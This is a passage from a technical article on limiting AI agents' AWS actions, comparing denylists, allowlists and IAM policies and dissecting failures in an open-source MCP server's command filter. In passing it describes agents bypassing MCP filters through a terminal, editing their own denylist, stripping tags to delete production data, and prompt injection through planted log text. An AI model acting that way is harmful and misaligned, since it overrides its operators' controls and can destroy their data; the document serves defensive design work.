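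### The case for refusing by default

The usual answer to an incomplete denylist is to replace it with an allowlist. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this idea among eight design principles in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it "fail-safe defaults", which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion, and credited it to E. Glaser in 1965. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, for a course on computer security.

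Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for preferring allowlists to denylists. In a large system nobody will think carefully about every object, so it is safer if the neglected ones are inaccessible. Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to notice, because they tend to block something people need, and those people soon complain. A denylist mistake tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

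A developer who misspells `aws ec2 describe-instances` on an allowlist will find out the first time the agent tries to list virtual machines, because the command will be blocked. Misspelling `aws iam delete-user` on a denylist leaves that command allowed, and the developer may not notice until the agent deletes a user.

A denylist lets through every dangerous operation it doesn't name, while an allowlist lets through only the ones it names. So when the cloud provider adds a dangerous operation, the allowlist blocks it by default and the denylist doesn't. Of IAM's 23 deletion operations, the sample denylist covers five and misses 18. An allowlist that contained only `aws iam list-users` and `aws iam get-user` would block all 23, but it would also leave the agent unable to do most other work.

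MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry, *CWE-184*, for protections that rely on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. MITRE notes that developers often adopt denylists as a quick fix and include only the best-known bad inputs. One of its examples is an AI agent platform whose list did not account for file paths containing `/./`, which allowed an attacker to run operating system commands.

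MITRE advises developers to use denylists only to detect suspicious activity and to rely on other protections, such as allowlists, to decide what is acceptable, mainly because a forbidden character can be written in too many ways. This applies less to the AWS server, which parses each command into a service and an operation before checking it against the denylist, so extra spaces or unusual quotation marks shouldn't matter. The server's problem is that many different operations can do the same damage, which better parsing doesn't fix.

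The main objection to allowlists is that they block legitimate work, and sometimes the refusal itself does harm. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that a system exists to use information, so someone who is refused more information is no worse off than before. This isn't true when the system controls a physical object. Massacci's most serious example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which, on his account, the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software and it denied them control.

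Massacci writes about aircraft, cars and heating systems, but cloud accounts share some of the problem because people depend on the services they run. An agent handling an outage at night may need to restart a machine or deactivate a stolen access key. If nobody put those commands on its allowlist, the outage continues or the thief keeps access. The comparison is limited because an engineer can normally run the command with separate credentials, whereas the pilots had no second set of controls. The comparison is stronger for a company that expects its agent to respond while everyone is asleep.

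For most agents, an allowlist causes less serious problems. The developer loses a few minutes whenever the agent needs an unlisted command, and may eventually get tired of adding entries and permit everything. An allowlist therefore works best when the task is narrow and predictable, such as producing a weekly cost report. If the agent helps with whatever a developer is doing, nobody can write the list in advance. Requiring consent for every change is a compromise, provided someone is there to answer.

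The IAM reference also suggests that read-only mode, the self-hosted AWS server's only allowlist, blocks permission changes, at least within IAM. AWS labels every "Permissions management" operation on that page "Write" as well, so read-only mode should refuse these operations if the server follows the labels.

### What better matching would close

Some of the gaps come from exact string matching, and a more flexible denylist would close them. If AWS supported wildcards, one entry for `aws iam delete-*` would cover all 23 IAM deletions and any that AWS adds later under the same verb. That entry would still miss three operations that begin with "Detach", three that begin with "Remove", and `DeactivateMFADevice`. Other services use other verbs. For example, `aws ec2 terminate-instances` permanently removes virtual machines.

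The wildcard would also stop an agent from making useful deletions, such as removing a leaked access key.

A denylist can block whole command groups, as Google's `gcloud` server does. This covers every command in a blocked group, including ones added later, but not commands for a new service outside it. Different groups can also contain commands that do the same thing. For example, blocking everything under `aws s3api` would leave `aws s3 rm` available, because the AWS CLI treats `s3` and `s3api` as separate groups.

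Checking a command's arguments could catch some cases that a list of command names cannot. A check could distinguish a test database from a production one when the names make it clear, or refuse a lifecycle rule that applies to a whole bucket. Argument checks would need more maintenance than a list of names, because somebody has to know which arguments matter for each command.

| Gap | Wildcards or command groups | Argument checks | Can a denylist of names alone close it? |
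|---|---|---|---|
| Commands nobody listed | Close it for covered verbs and groups | No help | Only until the next release |
| Same effect under another name | Close part of it | No help | Only if the author finds every name |
| Effects another service produces | Help only by blocking useful commands too | Close some cases | Only by blocking useful commands too |
| Arguments and settings | No help | Close cases where the command text identifies the target | No |
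| Reads that return secrets | Close part of it | Close some cases | Only for commands known to return secrets |
| Several harmless steps | Help only if they block one of the steps | Little help | Only for known sequences |
| Calls that never reach the server | No help | No help | No |

An allowlist blocks new and forgotten commands that a denylist would miss, but it also works by name. Once `aws rds delete-db-instance` is on the allowlist, the agent can delete the production database as easily as the test copy. If the agent can use the same credentials in a terminal, it can also run commands that aren't on the allowlist.

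## How IAM policy enforces the same restrictions, and where it falls short

An agent with a terminal can bypass the self-hosted MCP server's lists, but its requests still go to AWS, where IAM checks them. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the same evaluation process for requests from the web console, the AWS CLI and programs that call the API directly. A restriction in IAM can therefore cover every route that uses the same credentials, including a Python script or Terraform. Faults in the MCP server don't weaken IAM restrictions either, so the startup flaw that disabled the denylist in older versions didn't affect them.

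### How AWS evaluates a request

AWS rejects any request that no IAM policy allows, which it calls an implicit deny. The exception is a request from the root user, an identity with full access that comes with every account. An administrator who wants an agent to list virtual machines writes a policy that allows that action, and the agent can't do anything else, including use operations that AWS launches later.

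A policy can also contain an explicit deny, a statement that refuses an action outright. According to AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, AWS looks for these first, in every policy that applies to the request, and a single match ends the evaluation. If there is no match, AWS checks whether the policies allow the request. Six kinds of policy can affect the answer:

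| Kind of policy | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | A user, group or role | Grants permissions |
| Resource-based policy | A resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants permissions on that resource |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Caps what the identity's own policies can grant |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Caps permissions for that session |
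| Service control policy (SCP) | Accounts in an organisation | Caps what users and roles in those accounts may do |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | Accounts in an organisation | Caps what anyone may do to those accounts' resources |

For a role that gets its permissions from identity-based policies alone, the result is:

allowed actions = (identity policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCPs ∩ RCPs) − explicit denies

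An agent can take an action only if the role's own policies, the permissions boundary and the session policy all allow it. A missing boundary or session policy sets no limit. For example, if the role's policies let an agent read, write and delete stored objects but its session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. If somebody later gives the role permission to delete databases, that session still can't delete one.

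Resource-based policies can bypass some of these caps. If a bucket's policy grants deletion directly to an IAM user, that user can delete objects even when the user's boundary doesn't include deletion. If the policy grants deletion to a role instead, the role's boundary still limits it. An explicit deny blocks the action in both cases, so an administrator who wants to rule out an action should explicitly deny it, not just leave it out of a boundary.

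SCPs apply more broadly than a permissions boundary because they limit the permissions of every user and role in an account, even the root user. However, AWS notes that they affect only an organisation's member accounts, so they don't restrict an agent that works in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation.

### One denylist entry as an IAM statement

The denylist entry `aws iam delete-user` becomes this policy in IAM:

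```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "NeverDeleteUsers",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "iam:DeleteUser",
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

`Version` is the policy language's version date, and `Sid` is a label. `Action` names the API operation, and the asterisk after `Resource` makes the statement cover every user in the account. Once an administrator attaches the policy to the agent's role, `aws iam delete-user --user-name john` fails under that role whether it runs from the MCP server, a terminal or a script. It also fails for a developer who uses the same role.

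Unlike the server's policy file, IAM supports wildcards, so changing the action to `iam:Delete*` covers every IAM deletion. The administrator can also narrow the resource by replacing its asterisk with `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/john`, the identifier of John's user in account 111122223333. The agent can then delete other users but not John.

The denylist has to treat a test database and the customer database alike, but an IAM statement can use a condition to deny `rds:DeleteDBInstance` only when the database's `environment` tag, a label the customer attaches, has the value `production`. The statement would not protect a database with no tag, or one with the value `Production`, because AWS treats tag values as case-sensitive. An agent with permission to edit tags could also remove the tag before deleting the database. It is safer to allow deletion only for databases with the value `test`,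 because a missing or misspelt tag then blocks the deletion. The agent still shouldn't have permission to edit tags, since it could add the `test` value to a production database. Some AWS resources don't support permissions by tag, so this approach isn't always available.

IAM can also block several deletion commands with one statement. `aws s3 rm`, `aws s3api delete-object` and `aws s3api delete-objects` all need the `s3:DeleteObject` permission for an ordinary deletion, so denying that permission blocks all three. But files can still be lost in other ways, because deleting a specific old version needs `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, and setting a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete files later needs `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration`. A list of Deny statements is still a denylist, and its author can forget an entry, whereas a role that allows only reads prevents the agent from taking any of these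 actions.

### Giving the agent less access than its user

IAM can apply different limits to the developer and the agent if they use different identities. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to create roles for agents that are narrower than the equivalent roles for people. The developer then selects the agent's role in the MCP configuration, for example with `--profile agent-dev-role`.

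Restricting an agent through IAM policy depends on the developer choosing a restricted role for it. A security team can put a permissions boundary on that role, but the boundary has no effect if the developer connects the agent with an administrator's role instead. Putting the boundary on the administrator's role would also restrict the developer's own work.

Developers who write the agent's code can also have it request temporary credentials from AWS before each tool call, with a session policy attached. In AWS's example, an agent assumes a role for an hour under the `ReadOnlyAccess` policy. Those credentials don't permit deletion, even if the role does. The protection is weaker if the agent can also access the code's original credentials, because it could use them directly. AWS therefore recommends limiting the original role to basic permissions, such as writing logs.

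Users of Claude Code or Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, can't add a session policy to each call this way because they configure the assistant but don't control its code. A custom MCP server could add one for them.

### The managed server and its context keys

AWS launched the managed AWS MCP Server in preview on 30 November 2025 and made it generally available on 6 May 2026, according to MCP Directory's *AWS MCP Server Setup Guide (2026)*. The server succeeds the self-hosted AWS API MCP Server, and AWS describes it as a stateless proxy that makes API calls with the user's IAM credentials.

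An agent can also send a short Python script to the managed server's `run_script` tool, and the script can make several API calls and combine the results. AWS runs the script in a sandbox that has the user's IAM permissions but no network access. A list of command names would be a poor check here, because the script can assemble an operation's name while it runs. IAM checks the resulting API requests, so it doesn't need to interpret the script.

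InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* quotes Kunal Parsewar, an engineer at the security company ReliaQuest, who uses the server with Claude and complains that it has "no gateways to restrict certain actions or operations". Developers need administrator rights on the account to impose such restrictions through IAM.

AWS introduced two context keys that let administrators treat agents differently, and explained them in a post on 2 March 2026. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request comes through any AWS-managed MCP server. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. Callers can't forge either key because AWS sets them.

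AWS published a sample policy that lets an agent read files in S3 but not delete them. Its first statement allows the read actions `s3:GetObject` and `s3:ListBucket` on every resource, however the request is made. The second denies `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` on every resource if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true, so it blocks only deletions made through a managed MCP server.

Suppose a developer has this policy and another that allows every S3 action, and that the agent uses the developer's credentials:

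| Request | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a file | Managed server | AWS allows it |
| Agent deletes a file | Managed server | AWS refuses, because the Deny statement matches |
| Developer deletes a file | Terminal | AWS allows it, because the key isn't true |
| Agent deletes a file | Terminal | AWS allows it, for the same reason |

Without the broader policy, AWS would refuse all three deletions by default. The Deny statement only matters when something else allows deletion.

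The sample also has the usual weakness of a list. It doesn't mention `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, so in this example the agent could permanently delete a file's old versions through the managed server. An administrator can avoid this by replacing the second statement with one that denies everything except the two read actions:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
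  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}
  }
}
```

`NotAction` matches every action in every AWS service except the ones listed, so the statement works as an allowlist for the managed server. It doesn't affect the developer's direct access. The administrator would have to add more read actions before the agent could do much useful work.

Conditions are easy to get wrong when a request may lack the key they test. In its March post, AWS included a policy meant to allow access to EKS, its service for running software in containers, only through the EKS MCP server. One statement denied all EKS actions when `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` was not equal to that server's name. A direct request doesn't have this key, and IAM counts a missing value as "not equal", so the statement also blocked developers using the CLI. This was probably unintended, because AWS later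 published a version that also tests whether the request came through a managed server. The new version no longer blocks developers in a terminal, or agents using their credentials there.

AWS's documents are also inconsistent about `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`. AWS says in the IAM user guide that the key is false for direct calls, but says in its later post on securing agents that the key is absent. The S3 sample works in both cases, but a rule that tests for `false` may not work when the key is absent unless it uses the `BoolIfExists` operator, which also accepts a missing key.

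### When the agent takes another route

AWS acknowledges the problem in the table's last row. If an agent runs `aws s3 rm` through a shell, or calls AWS from a Python script on the laptop, the request bypasses the managed server. AWS then doesn't set the context keys, so the Deny statement has no effect. The keys identify the route a request took, and these credentials give IAM no other way to distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

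A rule that depends on these keys can therefore be bypassed in the same way as the denylist. Other IAM restrictions still apply: if the role lacks `s3:DeleteObject`, the agent can't delete an S3 object through either the MCP server or the shell. For this reason, AWS recommends least privilege, permissions boundaries and service control policies (SCPs). It also suggests removing the shell from agents that only need to work through MCP servers. A coding assistant is hard to use without a shell, so it is probably more practical for developers to give it a separate role with narrow permissions. The administrator's credentials also have to be kept where the agent can't find them.

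The self-hosted server doesn't attach these keys. A company can modify its own copy of the server to add session tags, which are labels on temporary credentials, and write IAM policies that check for them. This is less secure than AWS's context keys because the program that requests the credentials chooses the tags, so the company has to trust that nobody has changed the server's code.

Newer AWS products may make agents easier to tell apart. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent 2026 conference, with a verifiable identity for every agent and sub-agent. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes agents under the same IAM role and lets access policies use their identities. The preview supports only EKS and Bedrock AgentCore,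 so it doesn't help with a coding assistant on a laptop.

AWS Greenlight, also in preview, adds a check between the agent and IAM. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies tools and network destinations by default and checks each tool call against a company's approved policies. A language model drafts the policies, automated reasoning checks them for conflicts, and people approve them. AWS enforces the policies in a gateway or sandbox outside the agent's own software. If the agent's shell runs inside the sandbox, blocking network destinations could stop it from calling AWS directly, which a denylist in an MCP server cannot do. There is little evidence yet of how well this works because the product is so new.

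### Google's rule for tools that can make changes

Google Cloud has IAM deny policies that apply to MCP tools. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that blocks every tool Google hasn't marked as read-only. Its condition is:

```text
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The expression looks up whether the tool is labelled read-only and uses `false` if it finds no label. Google therefore treats an unlabelled tool as one that can make changes, and refuses the call. This is the safer default, and it keeps a new tool blocked until Google labels it. An administrator can apply the policy to a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation.

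AWS's sample policy checks the operation and the route the request took, whereas Google's checks a property of the tool. Google's approach works well when each tool does one thing, but less well for `run_gcloud_command`, which can list virtual machines or delete them. Google is unlikely to label that tool read-only, so the policy would probably block harmless queries along with deletions.

The policy also covers only Google Cloud's own MCP servers, and it controls only the permission to call a tool. An agent that runs `gcloud` in a terminal doesn't make an MCP tool call, so the policy wouldn't stop it from deleting a virtual machine that way. Google checks the permission at the project level, so these rules can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises projects and folders. As on AWS, the permissions of the underlying identity limit what the agent can do by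 other routes.

### Roles that allow more than the task needs

IAM's default refusal gives little protection if the agent's role allows almost everything. An administrator's role typically permits every action on every resource, so an agent with that role can use a new AWS operation immediately, as it could under a denylist.

To measure excess permissions, Oso, which sells permission tools for agents, and the data security company Cyera analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) reports that 96% of the permissions went unused. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) adds that the analysis covered 90 days and that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. The permissions were for business applications rather than cloud accounts, and a 90-day window can count permissions that a worker uses once a year as unused. Still,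 the gap is so large that a longer window probably wouldn't close it.

Tenable, which sells security software, reported in its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* that 18% of organisations had IAM roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could assume. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* reported that 52% of non-human identities, which are used by programs and services, had critical excessive permissions. The first figure is a share of organisations and the second is a share of identities, so they aren't directly comparable.

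The evidence on how often broad permissions lead to harm is weaker. In a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause. Teleport, which sells identity software for infrastructure, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders and found that companies that gave AI systems excessive access had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that didn't (InfoQ, *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise*, 2026). This is a correlation, and companies that grant broad access may also use AI more heavily, which would give them more opportunities for incidents.

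Oso, Tenable and Teleport all sell products for the problem they measured, and none of their figures shows how much access the average coding agent has. But the figures support AWS's warning against giving an agent a role designed for a person.

### Harm that the permissions allow

Even a narrow role must include the permissions the agent needs for its job, and IAM doesn't check why the agent makes a request. AWS gives the example of an agent that analyses storage costs, wrongly concludes that production data is unused, and deletes it to save money. IAM allows that deletion if the role permits it.

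Restricting the role to particular resources limits the damage an agent can do. An agent that cleans up temporary files might have permission to delete objects only in a `tmp/` folder. It could delete a temporary file that somebody still needed, but not the customer records in another folder. IAM doesn't count deletions, so an agent that can delete one file in the folder can delete all of them, and AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds.

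The MCP server itself can be the source of the harm. AWS describes "tool poisoning", in which somebody tampers with a server or a software library it uses, and the server copies sensitive data to an attacker. A denylist inside that server offers no protection because the attacker may control the code that checks it. IAM still limits the server to the agent's permissions, but the attacker can use all of those.

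Reading secrets is a problem for IAM too. An administrator can deny `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` or allow it for only one secret. But if the agent has a legitimate reason to fetch a password or an access key, the limits on its role don't control how it uses that secret afterwards.

Something similar happens when an AWS service acts under its own role. CloudFormation can manage a group of resources, called a stack, under a service role that may have more permissions than the agent. If the agent is allowed to delete the stack, CloudFormation can delete a database table in it even though the agent's own role denies `dynamodb:DeleteTable`. An SCP that denies the same action would normally block this because it also applies to the service role. Without one, the administrator has to know about this indirect route and deny `cloudformation:DeleteStack` as well.

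IAM also evaluates each request separately, so a role that allows both of the IAM commands that together replace a policy's contents will let the agent run them in sequence. A permissions boundary is a good defence because it limits what the role can do, whatever permissions the agent adds to it, provided the agent can't edit or remove the boundary.

### Deny statements that stopped working

During the preview, administrators could control the managed server with dedicated IAM actions, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` for tools that read data, and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` for tools that could make changes. AWS later replaced these actions with the context keys, and now warns that Deny statements using the old actions "no longer have any effect".

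Suppose a company denied `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` so that its agents could only read. The statement would remain in the policy unchanged, but it would no longer match anything, just like a misspelt denylist entry. The agents could then make any change that the developers' own permissions allowed.

The change also means that access to the server is no longer denied by default. Under the older model, a developer needed separate permission to use it. A developer who never had that permission can now connect an agent and use any AWS permissions they already hold. AWS made the change to simplify setup, and it does, but a company that wants to keep agents out now has to add a policy statement that denies every action on every resource when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. AWS suggests using an SCP to apply the statement across many accounts.

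An administrator can check for the problem by searching existing policies for `aws-mcp:` and then asking an agent with test credentials to make a harmless change. The second step matters because a valid policy may not do what its author expects.

### What a denylist adds to IAM

IAM controls requests to AWS but not what happens on the developer's laptop. The self-hosted server's built-in denylist covers part of that gap by refusing commands such as `aws emr ssh`, which opens a remote terminal where IAM would check only the agent's calls to AWS. A denylist can also block a command because of its effect on local files. If IAM lets an agent read an S3 object, it can't stop `aws s3 cp` from saving that object over an important file on the laptop.

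The self-hosted server can also prompt for consent, whereas IAM can only allow or refuse a request without waiting for someone to decide. IAM's closest equivalent is a condition that requires multi-factor authentication, where the user proves their identity with a second device. That condition applies to the session, so one sign-in can cover every command the agent runs for the next few hours. With `elicitList`, the server can prompt for consent before each deletion, which suits commands that are sometimes appropriate but can be disastrous at the wrong time.

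A denylist is also easier to set up. A developer can add an entry in a minute without any rights to administer IAM, while changing a role in a large company may mean asking another team and waiting days. A developer who has just noticed a dangerous command can therefore block it before the agent runs again. However, an agent that can edit files on the laptop may be able to remove the entry just as easily.

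These are good reasons to keep a denylist alongside IAM, and they are separate from the question of which dangerous commands each one catches. The table compares the two for the seven kinds of command that a denylist can miss:

| Gap | Denylist on the self-hosted AWS server | IAM policy |
|---|---|---|
| Commands nobody listed | Runs them | Refuses them by default, unless the role is broad enough to allow them |
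| Same effect under another name | Misses every name that isn't listed | Blocks all commands that need the denied permission; misses operations that need a different one |
| Effects another service produces | Can only block the command that sets them up | Can deny the setup, and an SCP can also limit the service's role; doesn't stop S3 from carrying out a lifecycle rule |
| Arguments and settings | Ignores them | Can limit access by account, Region, resource or tag where the service supports it |
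| Reads that return secrets | Blocks only listed commands | Can limit which secrets and files the agent reads; can't control later use outside AWS |
| Several harmless steps | Blocks a sequence only if it lists one of the steps | Checks each request separately; narrow roles and boundaries limit what a sequence can achieve |
| Calls that never reach the server | Doesn't check them | Checks every AWS request, but a rule that depends on the MCP context keys misses direct calls |

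## How deployed command filters have failed

A denylist can also fail because of a fault in the program that checks it. Published code and security advisories show such faults in released filters. One of the best documented is in aws-mcp-server, an open-source project by the developer alexei-led, not AWS. Like AWS's self-hosted server, it runs AWS CLI commands for an agent, but for part of 2025 its denylist was far longer than that server's. Later that year, alexei-led removed the whole filter.

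### Three layers and two modes

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has copies of the project's files. The sample settings in Glama's *AWS MCP Server Security Configuration Example* arrange the filter in three layers:

| Layer | Example | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | `aws iam create-user` | Blocks the command, unless a safe pattern also matches |
| Safe patterns | `aws iam list-`, `--help` | Overrides a match with a dangerous command |
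| Regular expressions (patterns that can match varied text, including arguments) | Any AWS command with `--debug` | Blocks the command, even if a safe pattern matches |

The filter includes safe patterns because a dangerous command can have a harmless form. For example, `aws iam create-user --help` prints instructions without creating a user. The filter is still a denylist because it allows any command that matches none of its layers.

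alexei-led documented the order as dangerous commands, then safe patterns, then regular expressions. Glama's copy of the code for version 1.3.0 checks the regular expressions first. This makes no difference to which commands get through, because a match with a regular expression blocks the command in either order.

Most of the safe patterns have no effect with the lists that alexei-led supplied. For example, `aws iam list-users` matches a safe pattern, but it would run anyway because it doesn't match any dangerous command. Only general patterns such as `--help` ever override a refusal. If a user listed `aws iam` itself as dangerous, the server would refuse every IAM command that didn't match a safe pattern, which amounts to an allowlist for one service. None of the project's sample settings do this.

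In strict mode, the default, the server enforced the rules. alexei-led described permissive mode as logging warnings but letting commands run. In the code, permissive mode skipped the checks and logged the same kind of warning for every command, even `aws s3 ls`. An operator therefore couldn't use the permissive mode log to find out which commands strict mode would block.

### What the list covered

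The sample settings contain 67 dangerous commands under 11 services, along with 17 regular expressions. Each entry is a prefix, so it blocks any command that begins with the same text.

| Purpose | Services (number of entries) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and accounts | IAM (21), Security Token Service (2), Organizations (7) | 30 |
| Logs and monitoring | CloudTrail (5), Config (4), GuardDuty (3), CloudWatch (3) | 15 |
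| Secrets, encryption keys and storage settings | Secrets Manager (4), KMS (5), S3 (5) | 14 |
| Network | EC2 (8) | 8 |

The list is best suited to stopping an intruder who wants to take over an account and hide the evidence. It blocks the creation of users, passwords and access keys, and several ways of turning off logs. It is much less useful against an agent that deletes the wrong thing. Fourteen entries are `delete-` commands, and nearly all remove a log, an alarm or a safeguard. The main exceptions are the entries for deleting secrets and for scheduling the deletion of encryption keys. Once a key is deleted, the data encrypted with it is lost.

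No entry covers terminating a virtual machine or deleting a database, a table or a stored object. The denylist therefore allows `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders`, as does AWS's much shorter sample policy. The instructions for alexei-led's project, reproduced in Archestra's *AWS Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, include example custom rules that block `aws dynamodb delete-table` to prevent accidents, but users had to add these rules themselves.

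### A settings file that weakened the filter

The server also had a built-in list of 56 prefixes, which applied if the user supplied no file. One prefix, `aws iam delete-`, covered every IAM deletion, so with this list the server refused `aws iam delete-user --user-name john`.

The sample file has no such entry, and the only IAM deletion it lists is `delete-virtual-mfa-device`. When the server loads a user's file, the file's entries for each service replace the built-in ones instead of adding to them. A user who installed the longer sample list to get more protection would therefore have lost the block on deleting John, as well as three other entries.

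This assumes that the server could read the file. In Glama's copy, two regular expressions contain an escape sequence that YAML, the file's format, doesn't permit. If the original has the same sequence, the server would have rejected the whole file, logged an error and kept the built-in list. John would be safe, but only by accident, and the user's own additions would have no effect.

Some entries probably never worked. The code takes the second word of a command as the service name and checks only the entries filed under that name. The five S3 entries begin with `aws s3api` but are filed under `s3`, and the four AWS Config entries begin with `aws configservice` but are filed under `config`, so the server would never compare these nine entries with the commands they name. The same goes for the three S3 regular expressions, including the one meant to stop an agent from making a bucket public.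 This is based on reading the code without running it.

The project's tests would not have caught the mistake. In the unit tests, also on Glama, the test for public bucket policies replaces the matching function with a stand-in that always reports a match, so it passes whether or not the real function works. Another test checks that the server blocks commands that terminate virtual machines and delete databases, but it uses a list made up for the test, and the list users received does not include those commands.

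### The removal

The filter was removed between about the end of May and the start of December 2025. Version 1.3.0, which fixed an earlier flaw that OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) dates to 28 May 2025, still had the filter. It was gone by 2 December, when Glama indexed a newer copy of the project's security document.

IAM is now the main protection. The other two are an operating system sandbox that limits where commands can write files, and a Docker container with few programs installed. The container includes the AWS CLI and some text tools such as `grep` and `sort`, but no compilers or package managers. It is a fairly robust kind of allowlist, because an agent can't run programs that aren't installed.

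Neither the sandbox nor the container limits what a command does in the cloud. On the page for version 1.7.0, alexei-led tells users that the server runs whatever AWS commands Claude requests. Users who upgraded but kept their administrator credentials lost the block on `aws iam create-user`, and nothing in IAM replaced it.

alexei-led, in *Security Architecture*, gives four reasons for the removal: filtering commands was the wrong layer, it was inconsistent, it gave false security, and the rules were a burden to maintain. Some of these apply to any command filter and others mostly to this one.

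alexei-led argues that AWS permissions belong in IAM, not in application code. The objection is good for the 67 prefixes, since nearly all of them name operations that an IAM policy could deny more reliably. It is weaker for some of the regular expressions. One blocked `--no-verify-ssl`, which stops the AWS CLI from verifying that it is talking to AWS. Another blocked `--debug`, which can print sensitive information on the user's machine. The CLI handles these options locally, so no IAM policy can deny them. Removing the filter removed these checks too, and neither the sandbox nor the container replaces them.

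alexei-led's second complaint is that the filter was inconsistent, because piped commands bypassed it. A pipe sends the output of one program to another, and the server let agents use pipes to search or sort what AWS returned. A server that accepts only a single AWS command doesn't have this problem, so the objection applies mainly to this one.

The evidence is mixed even for this server. In version 1.3.0, the code checks the AWS command at the start of a pipe and compares the later programs with an allowlist. alexei-led's tests in *test_security_integration.py* check that the server refuses a pipe that starts by creating a user and one that ends in `sudo`, which runs programs with administrator rights. Simple pipes therefore did not bypass the filter, at least in that version.

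More complicated text may have gotten past the filter. At one stage the server passed commands to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and alexei-led warned that this risked command injection, where crafted text makes the shell run something extra. The filter and the shell interpret the text separately, and any difference between their interpretations can let a command through. Version 1.3.0 fixed a command injection flaw that the security company Snyk rated 9.4 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* (2025).

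Trend Research reported another flaw on 3 September 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) places it in the handling of the "allowed commands list", which may be the list of programs that can follow a pipe, and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The vendor rejected the report in December. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5059* (2026) describes a related flaw in the same terms, names alexei-led's project, and lists every version up to 1.7.0 as affected, with no fix. These reports support the complaint about pipes, but they also suggest that removing the denylist did not make the server secure. An attacker who gets a shell to run their own commands can read the credentials the server uses, and IAM then limits only what those credentials can do.

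Pattern matching can be circumvented, as alexei-led says, but some of this filter's weakness came from how it matched. It compared the raw text of a command with a prefix, so typing the same command differently could change whether it matched. AWS's server avoids most of that problem by parsing the command first. Some of the general safe patterns could also match anywhere in the command, including inside an argument, so the filter could allow a command it would otherwise have refused because a resource's name happened to match one. Better code would fix both problems, but it would still miss dangerous commands that nobody had listed.

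The risk of circumvention also depends on whether the filter faces a mistake or an attack. A simple pattern will often stop an agent that picks the wrong database, because the agent isn't trying to get past it. An attacker who has planted instructions in a log file may try many versions. alexei-led's security model assumes a trusted user, but prompt injection is still possible when the user is trusted.

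"False security" also implies that users gave their agents broader permissions because they trusted the filter. This is plausible, but alexei-led offers no evidence of it. Even while the filter was in place, the instructions described narrow IAM permissions as critical. The clearest example of false security is probably the S3 entries. The instructions listed `aws s3api put-bucket-policy` as a blocked command, but the code didn't block it.

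**Maintenance burden** is the most widely applicable reason that command denylists fail, and the project's own files illustrate it. The sample settings add 15 entries to the built-in list and omit four. The instructions contain a third version, which includes a command, `aws config delete-configuration-recorder`, that doesn't exist under that name in the AWS CLI. One small project could not keep three copies of a list consistent, even before AWS added any new operations. IAM policies need maintenance too, but an outdated narrow role usually blocks operations the agent needs rather than allowing ones it shouldn't run.

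The four reasons make a strong case for using IAM as the main restriction, but a weaker one for removing the filter completely. alexei-led could have kept a short list for the local options that IAM can't control. Deleting the filter may still have been sensible for someone maintaining a free project, because a broken filter that users trust could be worse than no filter.

### Failing open and failing closed

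AWS security bulletins describe how some of the company's own command filters failed. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in public databases, and many have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

The most relevant flaw for denylists is CVE-2026-16584, which AWS published on 23 July 2026. It affected versions 0.2.13 to 1.3.46 of the self-hosted AWS API MCP Server, and version 1.3.47 fixed it. Amazon scored it 7.3 (high), according to NVD's *CVE-2026-16584 Detail* (2026).

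When the server starts, it loads the data it needs to enforce the user's policy file. In the affected versions, if the data failed to load, the server kept running and skipped the policy check for every command until somebody restarted it. AWS mentions poor connectivity as a possible cause of the failure.

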